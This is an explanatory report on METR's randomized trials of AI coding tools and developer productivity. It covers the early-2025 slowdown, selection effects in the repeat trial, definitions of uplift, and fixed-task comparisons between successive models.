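If developers can choose not to use an AI tool, know when it helps, and want to finish quickly, having access to it should never make them slower. An explanation of the slowdown therefore has to cover both why using the tools took extra time on these tasks and why developers kept using them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using interviews, surveys, screen recordings and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence on the other ten. The subsets are small, and the researchers describe this part of their work as speculative.

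The causes with some support are:

- **Over-optimism.** Developers expected AI to save time and still believed afterwards that it had, so they had no reason to stop.
- **Familiarity.** The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar, or that they could do without looking anything up. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought AI had saved him three hours.
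- **Large, complex repositories.** Developers described models that edited unrelated parts of a file or introduced as many errors as they fixed.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** Maintainers knew, for example, that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. The model did not, and it was hard to tell it everything of this kind.

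In the labelled screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also spent more time prompting and more time idle. A 19% slowdown means that about 16% of the time on AI-allowed tasks was extra (0.19/1.19), so these activities took enough time to matter. But the labellers started with the shortest videos, and the percentages may differ on longer tasks.

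Idle time fits what some participants have said. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalled looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. He added that he did this much less during the trial, when he was more conscientious. If being recorded also made others more conscientious than usual, the trial may have understated how much time developers normally lose this way.

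The jsdom maintainer's experience illustrates several of the supported causes. The agent did not match the style of neighbouring test files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. When turning web specifications into code, the model tended to work from an outdated, memorized version of the specification, and one model kept adding a constant that the specification does not contain. He had expected AI to be good at this task because specifications are written almost like programs. When AI was not allowed, he wrote code without distraction in a project he had known for more than a decade.

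The most important unresolved explanation is probably that developers traded speed for ease. After the study, 69% of them continued to use Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it. The benefit may have been less tiring work, which the trial's time endpoint does not measure. AI may also have led developers to do more than the tasks required. The 47% increase in code per forecast hour fits this explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.16). However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than those who said it had not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

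Several developers said the experiment had sometimes led them to use AI more than was sensible. The tasks were also shorter than their usual work, which could have affected the result in either direction, since short, well-defined tasks suit both AI and experts. People who depend heavily on AI may not have taken part because they would lose it on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another such study for this reason.

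The researchers found evidence against some mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor is unlikely to be the cause. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was disallowed. They mostly used the best models available, and other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results.

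### Unfinished tasks and the quality of the code

Becker and colleagues asked developers to commit to completing all their assigned tasks. Otherwise, developers might have finished only the easy tasks when AI was disallowed, which would have made AI look slow.

Three developers left a total of 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left a total of 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%. Excluding only those with unfinished AI-disallowed tasks gives a slowdown of 42%, which shows how much the estimate can change when it is based on part of this sample.

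Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. Those 11 matter most because they would probably have taken a long time, and their times are missing from the analysis. The developers said the AI rule had not influenced their decisions, and the researchers agreed after reading the dropped tasks. This is reassuring, but the developers may not have known exactly why they gave up.

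The researchers also dropped three developers partway through and excluded all their work. Two belonged to a project that had paused, and the third had used AI on many tasks where it was forbidden. Excluding him was reasonable because his data could not show what happens without AI, but he probably valued AI more than most.

The 19% slowdown could overstate or understate the loss in productivity, depending on whether the code written with AI was better or worse. Project reviewers held code from both arms to a high standard. Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes on tasks where AI was allowed and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers informally judged the pull requests to be similar in quality, but blind grading of the code would have been stronger evidence.

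Twenty-seven tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study. For these, the main analysis uses the average correction time from the same arm. As an extreme test, the researchers assumed an hour of corrections for one arm and none for the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so missing reviews cannot explain it.

### Experience with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Critics argued that the trial had measured people learning a tool. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective* pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, who had been considerably faster when using it.

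Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect in several ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and there was no clear trend over the first 50 hours of use. The evidence from the single fast developer weakened after publication, when a second participant told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks moves the estimate for people above 50 hours from about 25% less time to roughly no change.

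These checks make it unlikely that a few more days of practice would have reversed the result, but two people are too few to show what a highly skilled user would achieve. Quentin Anthony, who also took part, recommends starting new chats often, matching the model to the job and limiting the time spent on prompting, according to The Decoder (2025). In an interview with DX, he rejected the suggestion that the participants were poor developers and said the trial was about "task-model fit".

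Studying heavy users poses a further difficulty, because someone who has relied on AI for a year may have become slower without it. Their slower work in the AI-disallowed arm would then increase the measured speedup. Whether that increase should count depends on whether the trial is meant to estimate the effect of taking AI away from people now or the effect of having introduced it in the first place.

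### Sixteen developers

The trial mainly compared tasks, so the relevant sample size for measuring how AI affected these 16 developers' work is the 246 tasks. The small number of developers matters when extending the result to others. About three quarters of them were slower with AI, and a different 16 might have included more who were faster.

Becker and colleagues calculated the interval in several ways. Allowing for similarity between tasks done by the same developer changed it little. They also repeatedly resampled the 16 developers, and then each developer's tasks, to reflect chance in recruitment as well as in task assignment. This gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval starts at only +2%, so it could widen only slightly before including zero.

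None of these methods can represent kinds of developers who did not join the trial. The researchers recruited many of the participants through their own networks and did not sample them at random from a larger group.

### Mature codebases

The developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects were old, large and strict about quality. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their result applies. They think it may explain why their finding differs from those of Peng and colleagues and of Google's researchers, whose participants worked on small or unfamiliar programs. They also say their result doesn't rule out substantial speedups on new projects.

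The trial provides moderate evidence for this. Developers rated their familiarity with each task only in the second half of the study, and even the tasks they rated less familiar came from projects they had worked on for years. A proper test would randomize AI access on both codebases developers know and ones they don't.

The age of the code could easily distort a comparison between fields of research. An interpretability researcher may write a short script for one experiment and never open it again, while an ML engineer maintains a training system that dozens of people depend on. If AI sped up the researcher more, that might be because her code was new, and she might gain much less on a large shared library.

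### How much another trial might differ

The independent reanalysis of this trial separates three parts of a trial's result:

measured effect = average effect across all such trials + this trial's departure from that average + chance

The trial itself provides an estimate of the last part, with a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale. A single trial can't show how much effects typically vary from trial to trial, so the reanalysis takes this from two collections of other trials. The typical variation was 0.22 in the medical collection and 0.31 in the economic one, about three and four times the standard error. If trials of AI assistance differ as much as this, most of the uncertainty about the next one comes from the choice of people, tasks and tools, and recruiting more of the same developers would not remove it.

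The most prominently quoted range, from 55% less time to 193% more, is based on the economic trials. It describes the average effect across all such trials. The same calculation gives a wider range for the result of one new trial, from 71% less time to 351% more, or speedups between 3.5 and 0.22. The medical trials, combined with information on how much average effects vary, give a range from 50% less time to 143% more. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slows people down on average is between 66% and 79%.

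These ranges depend heavily on the borrowed figures. The economic collection contains only 33 studies, and nothing about them shows that AI trials should vary to the same degree. The ranges are probably too narrow, according to the reanalysis, because the effect of AI could change drastically once it does a task outright instead of assisting with it. For the 16 developers in the trial, the reanalysis changes the estimated slowdown by only one or two percentage points. It gives good reason to doubt that 19% is a general fact about AI and programming, but little reason to conclude that the trial found nothing.

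### Early 2025 and later

The trial indicates that in early 2025, access to AI tools probably slowed experienced developers working on short tasks in large projects they knew well. The 20% to 40% time savings that people expected did not occur, and that would still be true if AI's actual effect on these tasks was zero.

Becker and colleagues studied only software development, and they did not claim that AI slows down most developers. They said that even the models of early 2025 might produce a speedup with much more experience, better prompting or tools adapted to a particular repository. They also did not claim that AI was useless on these projects. In early tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often, on their own, write the core of a solution to issues from the same repositories, but they typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

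METR also warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work. By the summer of 2025, the jsdom maintainer thought it would be better to write detailed instructions and run agents on all his AI-allowed tasks at once, reviewing one agent's code while the others worked. The trial didn't test this approach, because he had worked on one task at a time. METR repeated the trial with late-2025 tools and found signs of a speedup, but the results were too unreliable to estimate its size.

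## Why METR's repeat trial could not give a reliable estimate

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with the same basic design as its first but a much larger sample of 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable estimate of how much AI was helping. The main reason was *selection effects*, biases that arise because certain people or tasks stay out of a trial.

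### The raw results

Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Interval | Speedup | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
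| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both groups' intervals in the second trial include zero effect. However, if the intervals are 95% intervals, the change from +19% to −18% between trials is about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance in assigning the tasks would usually produce.

But the +19% covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who agreed to return for lower pay. Results also vary between trials. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* took a spread of 0.22 from medical trials. With that spread, the gap between two trials would have a standard deviation of 0.31 on the log scale even if AI had not improved, and the gap here is 0.37. This comparison is rough, because two trials that share ten developers should differ by less than two unrelated trials.

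METR (2026) still thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this view mostly on conversations with participants, and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### The people and tasks that stayed out

Joining the trial meant doing about half of the submitted work without AI, and a growing share of developers told METR they did not want to do that. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI, which they enjoyed. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial is therefore missing the developers who expect the most from AI.

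Developers who did join could still keep using AI on the tasks where they most wanted it by not submitting those tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had done this. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. If that forecast was right, the trial was missing tasks that AI would have sped up tenfold. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, so we cannot infer from it how many tasks each of them held back.

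METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but that the lower pay probably contributed. It can't separate their effects, because the pay and the tools changed at the same time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have 100 tasks, 50 with a speedup of 1.1 and 50 with a speedup of 4. The geometric mean (the average taken on the log scale) is √(1.1 × 4) = 2.10. Now the developers withhold 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up most, which leaves 50 at 1.1 and 30 at 4:

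e^((50 × ln 1.1 + 30 × ln 4) / 80) = 1.79

Randomization still gives the correct figure for the 80 remaining tasks, 1.79, but that figure is wrong for the developers' work as a whole. A larger trial would narrow the interval around 1.79 without correcting this error.

Withholding tasks could also distort a comparison between two kinds of research. Suppose AI helped ML engineers and interpretability researchers equally, but only the engineers withheld those 20 tasks. The measured speedup would be 1.79 for the engineers and 2.10 for the interpretability researchers, so AI would wrongly appear to help the interpretability researchers more.

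The argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. Their forecasts in the first trial suggested that they probably do, at least roughly, so METR is probably right that the selection pushed its estimate down. METR also says the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing minority may include the heaviest users of AI.

### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

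When developers withhold tasks before randomization, they change which tasks the result applies to. Abandoning tasks after randomization is worse, because the two arms then no longer contain similar tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Suppose that half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 8, and that AI halves both times. The typical times (geometric means) are then 4 hours without AI and 2 with it, a speedup of 2. If developers abandon half of the long AI-disallowed tasks, the typical time in that arm falls to 3.2 hours and the speedup appears to be 1.6. Adjusting for developers' advance forecasts can correct part of this error, but only to the extent that the forecasts identify the tasks that would have taken longest.

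Coding agents also made time harder to record. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated until it finished. For example, a developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent might run alone for another 40. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the speedup is 3 when she reports her own 20 minutes and 1 when she reports the full hour. Both figures are defensible, since the first is based on her working time and the second on elapsed time. Developers who switch between tasks all day may not remember either time accurately.

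A trial that has people do one task at a time also misses any gain from running several agents at once. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) studied seven of METR's technical staff. The person with the largest estimated time savings averaged more than two main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is only a correlation, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. METR suggests that future trials let participants work on several issues at once or give them larger issues to divide among agents.

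Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed between the arms, such as in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote more of these with AI, the time comparison understates the benefit of AI. METR considered the problems with unfinished tasks, time records and quality less severe than the selection effects.

### An outside reanalysis

METR published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used them to examine how much the effect of AI varied. If AI helped some tasks and developers much more than others, leaving out the ones it helped most could hide a large speedup.

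For the whole sample, TFD estimates that AI cut time by 6%, a speedup of 1.06. The reanalysis also splits the tasks by the developers' own forecasts. AI cut time by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. To compare developers, TFD fitted a model with a separate AI effect for each one. The largest effect was a 25% cut in time, or a speedup of 1.33.

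The split by forecast is fairly crude. TFD first tried using the forecast saving directly, got odd results, and settled on the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because higher thresholds gave bigger differences. An hour is also a larger share of some tasks than others, so a ten-hour task with a forecast saving of 10% passes the threshold, but a 50-minute task that AI could do in five minutes does not. The model for developers probably understates how much they differ, because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall mean and each developer did only about 14 tasks on average. TFD gives no intervals for these figures.

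TFD also makes a rough allowance for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks would have gained as much extra from AI as the tasks with large forecast savings did, and that the missing developers resemble the developer with the largest effect. Averaging the observed and assumed halves gives a 20% cut in time, or a speedup of 1.25. TFD chose inputs that lean towards a high figure and does not present it as a best guess.

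The allowance could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that half the tasks are missing, which is probably too many, because METR thinks the selection affected a minority. But the missing tasks may have gained far more than anything in the data. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are missing and the rest have a speedup of 1.06. If the missing tasks resemble the work of TFD's biggest gainer, whose speedup was 1.33, the overall speedup is 1.11. If they resemble the issue that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the overall speedup is 1.66. Nobody timed the missing tasks, so reanalysing the data cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

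### How AI changes the choice of tasks

Even with complete data, task substitution would have remained a problem. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suit AI agents. Such substitution is why METR's three measures of uplift can differ.

In a May 2026 note, METR defines the measures as ratios. "Old tasks" are those a person would do on a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" are those she does once it is.

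- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with it
- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with it
- uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without it

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, and she still splits her day equally.

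| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

Her old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so the uplift is 8/6 = 1.33, or +33%. Her new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so the uplift is 12/8 = 1.5, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how the work is valued. If its value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or +41%.

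The gain in value falls between the other two, and METR shows that this holds generally under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Economists have known the equivalent result for price indices since the 1920s. It follows from the options the engineer turned down. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and produced 1.33 times as much of everything. She chose another mix, so the new work must be worth at least 1.33 times the old. Before AI, her new mix would have taken 12 hours and she had 8, so she could have produced two thirds of it. She preferred four of each, so the new work is worth at most 1.5 times the old.

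The gap between the bounds widens as the speedups grow. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the measures become +67%, +124% and +200%.

### When the order fails

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state the assumptions behind the inequality. One is that people divide their time to get the most value from it. Another is that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. Without this second assumption, "uplift in value" can mean several things. For example, it can mean how much longer someone would need without AI to match the value of her old work, or to match the value of her new work, and the two can differ.

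According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized the assumptions about value, and the METR economists replied that their main point still holds under broader assumptions.

The assumption that people allocate their time well is more doubtful. METR lists several ways in which it can fail:

- People act on the speedup they think they get, which may not be the real one.
- They may spend time on AI now because they expect to get better at it.
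- An employer may find it hard to give them a reason to maximize their output.
- There is no standard way to divide work into tasks in the first place.

METR says that mistaken beliefs about where AI helps can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer's documents and pull requests still take an hour each without AI, but AI now halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests. She believes the opposite, so she moves to one hour of documents and seven of pull requests. The uplift on her old tasks is still 1.33. Her new tasks, two documents and seven pull requests, would have taken 9 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is only 1.13. By the square-root formula, the value of her day has fallen by 6%. Such mistakes are plausible, given how badly developers in the first trial judged their own speedup.

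Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, adds that people may write more code because it has become fun. He also gives examples of barely useful work at METR, such as diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. They are consistent with the inequality, but they can make the uplift on new tasks many times larger than the uplift in value.

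Knowing the speedup on some tasks therefore doesn't settle how much more a person produces. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, works out the range. If tasks that took a share s of someone's time become β times as fast, and she allocates her time well, her output rises by a factor of between

1 / ((1 − s) + s/β) and β

If a researcher becomes five times faster at tasks that took a tenth of her time, her overall productivity rises by a factor of between 1.09 and 5. The factor is 1.09 if she needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and 5 if the faster work can fully replace the rest. If she keeps spending a tenth of her time on those tasks, it is about 1.17.

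### Which uplift the trial estimated

A trial that randomizes tasks compares completion times on tasks that people listed beforehand. It can't estimate uplift in value, because it holds the tasks fixed and uplift in value includes the benefit of changing them. The trial estimates something like uplift on old tasks if people list the work they would have done before AI, or something like uplift on new tasks if they list the work they do now.

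Developers in METR's trial chose tasks with AI in mind, then left out some that they did not want to do without it. The resulting estimate was closest to the uplift on new tasks, but it missed some of the largest gains. The trial also weighted each task equally on the log scale, whereas METR's three measures weight tasks by their hours.

Both differences can matter a lot. In the example with five-hour pull requests, the engineer's new tasks are four documents with a speedup of 1 and four pull requests with a speedup of 5. The uplift on new tasks is 3, but the geometric mean is only √5 ≈ 2.24. If she withholds three of the pull requests, the trial's estimate drops to 1.38, below even the uplift of 1.67 on old tasks.

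METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. That is reasonable if productivity means speed on the work they now do, but less certain if it means the value of that work. If many of the withheld tasks were Cadillac tasks, including them would have raised the measured speedup but added little to the value of the developers' work.

The change in tasks also makes the two trials harder to compare. Cunningham points out that participants in the first trial were mostly not using AI, while participants in later trials would be. Some of the change from +19% to −18% may therefore come from developers picking tasks that suit AI, and some from better tools. To isolate the effect of better tools, a trial would have to test both generations of AI on the same tasks.

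### METR's six alternatives

METR proposed six other ways to study productivity. It spells out some of the trade-offs, and the earlier trials suggest the rest.

| Proposal | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people accept working without AI and finish their tasks | Higher hourly cost, and little evidence about long projects |
| Observational data, such as commits and transcripts of AI sessions | People work as usual, and nobody gives up AI | No control group, so someone has to estimate the time without AI |
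| Questionnaires and studies of how people use their time | Cheap, and can cover value as well as speed | People misjudge their own speedup |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Participants can't withhold the tasks that AI helps with most | The result may not apply to other tasks |
| Evaluations of AI agents working alone | No need to recruit developers or take AI away from them | No direct measure of how much a person gains |
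| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |

METR tested the observational approach on its own staff. It used an AI model to analyze 5,305 transcripts of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive each person became, because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI and the model usually gave longer estimates than humans did. One person said that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

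The research group Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less of Codex or built it differently.

Randomizing developers has an advantage that METR does not mention. If developers chose their tasks after learning whether they could use AI, the trial could capture task substitution. It could also estimate uplift in value if someone could put a value on the results, which may be feasible for a product with sales figures but is much harder for research. However, randomizing developers requires the group without AI to give it up for the whole trial, and Kwa says that developers' preference for AI has already ruled out a randomized trial of how much it helps them.

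A fixed task avoids this difficulty if both arms have AI and differ only in the model. METR tried this in a later pilot. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8.

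## Trials that compare AI models on one fixed research task

On 30 November 2026, METR researchers Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published a pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two models and gave everyone the same fine-tuning script to speed up. The Fable 5 group needed roughly 4.4 hours of active human time to match the result the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8.

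METR ran the pilot to try out a method and released it as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research. The 1.8 figure comes from one task and one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research in general.

### From a score to a speedup

The web server trial had a natural finish, when the program passed its tests. A script has no such point, because someone can always try to shave off another minute. The researchers therefore need a score that they can measure at any hour, and a rule for turning scores into times. One way to do it is as follows:

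1. Save each working version of the script, along with the active hours the participant had spent by then.
2. Time all the saved versions on the same hardware. Reject any that no longer do the job, for example because they train on less data.
3. For each participant, plot the best valid run time so far against active hours.
4. Take the median across the participants in each arm, which gives one curve per arm.
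5. Read off where the older model's curve stands at eight hours. This is the target.
6. Find when the newer model's curve first reaches the target, and divide eight hours by that time.

A participant's best result so far can only improve, so an arm's median curve reaches the target when half of its participants have reached it. The method therefore compares the arms' median times to reach the target. It also handles censoring well, because participants who never reach the target still count in the slower half, whereas the averages in the web server trial left such participants out.

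In the invented results below, the script takes 60 minutes to run at the start.

| Script's run time | Hours with older model | Hours with newer model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 25 minutes | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 20 minutes | not reached | 7 | more than 1.14 |

The older model's eight-hour result is 25 minutes, so the reported speedup would be 2. If the trial had stopped after two hours, the reported speedup would have been 1.25. Here the newer model helps most with the harder improvements, perhaps because everyone spends the first hour reading the script. The speedup could instead be largest for easy targets if a newer model applied all the standard tricks within half an hour and both groups then got stuck on the same problem. METR's 1.8 is the speedup at the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, and the speedup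 could be higher or lower at other levels.

Dividing eight hours by four gives the right speedup only if the older model's group was still improving at the end. Suppose that group had reached 25 minutes after five hours and then made no further progress. The division would still give 2, but the time to reach 25 minutes would have fallen only from five hours to four, a speedup of 1.25.

Where the newer model's curve is flat, a small error in the target causes a large error in the speedup. If luck had moved the older group's final result by two minutes, the target could have been 27 or 23 minutes. By linear interpolation between the rows of the table, the newer group would reach 27 minutes in 3.6 hours, a speedup of 2.2, but would need 5.2 hours to reach 23 minutes, a speedup of 1.5. A confidence interval for the speedup therefore has to include uncertainty about both the target and the newer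 group's times. An analyst can do this by repeatedly resampling the participants in both arms and redoing every step from the curves onwards. If the newer group never reaches the target in a resample, the analyst can conclude only that the speedup there is below 1.

Comparing final scores would avoid these problems, but it would measure how good the results are instead of how much time was saved. If the newer group ends with a script that takes 19 minutes and the older group with one that takes 25, the newer group's final result is only 24% better, although the speedup in the same trial is 2. A large saving in time can come with a small gain in score when improvements get harder to find.

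A trial that measures only time can also miss a benefit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared people with and without AI on four set tasks. Those with AI scored 25% more points on average, but the difference in time was not statistically significant. They also scored 61% more points per minute, which suggests that they may have been somewhat faster too, although averaging ratios could account for part of that. On one task, which involved monitoring processes or materials, AI raised quality by 22% and had no effect on time. People who decide when to stop can use a better tool to do better work instead of finishing sooner. Measuring the time to reach a fixed score removes most of this ambiguity, if the score covers everything that matters about the work.

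### Leaving out the group without AI

METR listed fixed tasks among its alternatives in February 2026, but it was still thinking of comparing people with and without AI. The pilot gave everyone AI, which removed the main reason developers had stayed out of the repeat trial.

Researchers comparing two models may also be able to hide which one each participant is using, by putting both behind the same interface and removing the models' names. Participants might still guess from a model's speed or style, and researchers would need to keep them from using their own AI subscriptions. Even so, participants' expectations should distort this comparison less than one between AI and no AI.

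In a note on lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) points out that most of the costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. This holds less well for a trial with a single research task, because someone who has already spent eight hours speeding up a script cannot do it afresh with a second model. A third model therefore requires a third group of people.

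The main limitation of this design is that it doesn't measure speedup over unaided work. In the pilot, Fable 5's speedup relative to Opus 4.6 was 1.8. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down on this task, with a speedup of 0.7 over unaided work, Fable 5's speedup over unaided work would be 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. If Opus 4.6 tripled their speed, Fable 5's would be 5.4. The pilot's result is consistent with both cases, so it can inform a forecast of how much the next model will add, but not an estimate of how much AI has already accelerated research.

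Comparing two assisted groups also does not show what the people contributed. To find out, researchers can run each model on the script with no person involved. If the newer model reaches the target by itself overnight, the active hours in its arm partly reflect how long people chose to stay involved, and a participant who trusted the model more might have logged only twenty minutes. If the model alone gets stuck well short of the target, the human hours were probably necessary.

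A speedup in active time can also come with a longer wait. If people with the older model work for 8 hours and wait for 4, while people with the newer one work for 4.4 hours and wait for 8, the speedup in active time is 1.8, but elapsed time rises from 12 hours to 12.4. A project that can't continue until the script is ready would therefore gain nothing.

### Multiplying speedups between successive models

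If each trial compares a new model with the last one, it is tempting to multiply the results to find the total speedup over several generations. For models A, B and C, the calculation is:

speedup from A to C = (time with A ÷ time with B) × (time with B ÷ time with C)

The two completion times with B cancel only if they are the same quantity, so both trials must use the same task, the same sort of people and the same score. If the second trial recruits more experienced engineers, who need less time with B, the product no longer describes either group.

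The requirement about the score is easy to break, because the method sets a new target for each trial. In the invented example, where A is the older model and B the newer one, the first trial finds a speedup of 2 because people with B take four hours to match A's eight-hour result of 25 minutes. The second trial's target is B's eight-hour result of 19 minutes, which people with model C reach in five hours, a speedup of 1.6. Multiplying the two speedups gives 3.2. But if people with C need three hours to get the script down to 25 minutes, the speedup at that level is 4/3 = 1.33 from B to C and 8/3 = 2.67 from A to C. The figure of 3.2 combines speedups at two different levels and is not the speedup from A to C at either.

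Researchers could keep the first target in every later trial, alongside the new one. This works for a few generations of models, until a model reaches the old target within minutes and most of the measured time is spent reading the instructions.

Errors also accumulate when results from several trials are multiplied together. Suppose each of four independent trials finds a speedup of 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 2.24. The combined speedup is 1.6⁴, or about 6.6. On the log scale, its standard error is √4 = 2 times that of one trial, so the interval runs from about 3.3 to 13. Using the same participants' results with model B in both the A–B and B–C comparisons would reduce the error. If both comparisons use the same score, chance variation in B's group cancels, leaving a comparison between A's group and C's group. But if researchers recruited those two groups a year apart, participants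 were not randomly assigned between them, and the later group may know more about working with AI.

Systematic errors are worse, since adding participants won't reduce them. If each trial overstates the speedup by 10%, four successive trials overstate the total speedup by 46%. A consistent bias like this is plausible, because companies have good reason to train new models on tasks with clear scores, which are the easiest to train on and also the most convenient for a trial.

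### Repeating the same tasks with each new model

The practice of scoring AI research tasks against human results goes back to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024. Human experts also attempted the tasks in eight-hour sessions, so researchers could compare AI agents with people who had a known amount of time. Such human baselines could help with the missing no-AI group. If some people attempt a task without AI while they are still willing to, researchers can compare later trials on the same task with those people's times. The comparison is no longer randomized, but it gives the chain of speedups a starting point.

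METR already gives successive AI models the same scored task to complete alone. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used the task again for Mythos 5.2. Largely because of that result and information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", a judgement limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. Reusing the task makes the two models easier to compare, but it does not measure how much faster a person would work with either of them.

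One proposal would do something similar for people, using a standing list of perhaps fifty tasks that are worth doing, fairly hard and easy to score. With each major release, participants would attempt the tasks with either the new model or the previous one. Having fifty tasks would largely fix the main weakness of the pilot and show which kinds of work each model speeds up. Nobody should do the same task twice, so the organisers would have to rotate people between tasks or keep recruiting.

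The cost of a trial depends mostly on how long the tasks are. If two people attempt each of fifty tasks with each of two models, the trial needs 200 attempts. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, those attempts would cost $30,000 for one-hour tasks and $240,000 for eight-hour tasks, before computing costs. A trial with short tasks is affordable enough to repeat at every model release, but short tasks leave out most of what makes research slow.

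A list of this kind would also become outdated. If the solutions become public, later models may learn them in training, so the organisers would have to keep them private. Some tasks would become too easy to distinguish between models, and others would stop mattering because nobody does that work by hand any more. If the list never changes, it could show ever larger speedups on old tasks that take up less and less of a researcher's week.

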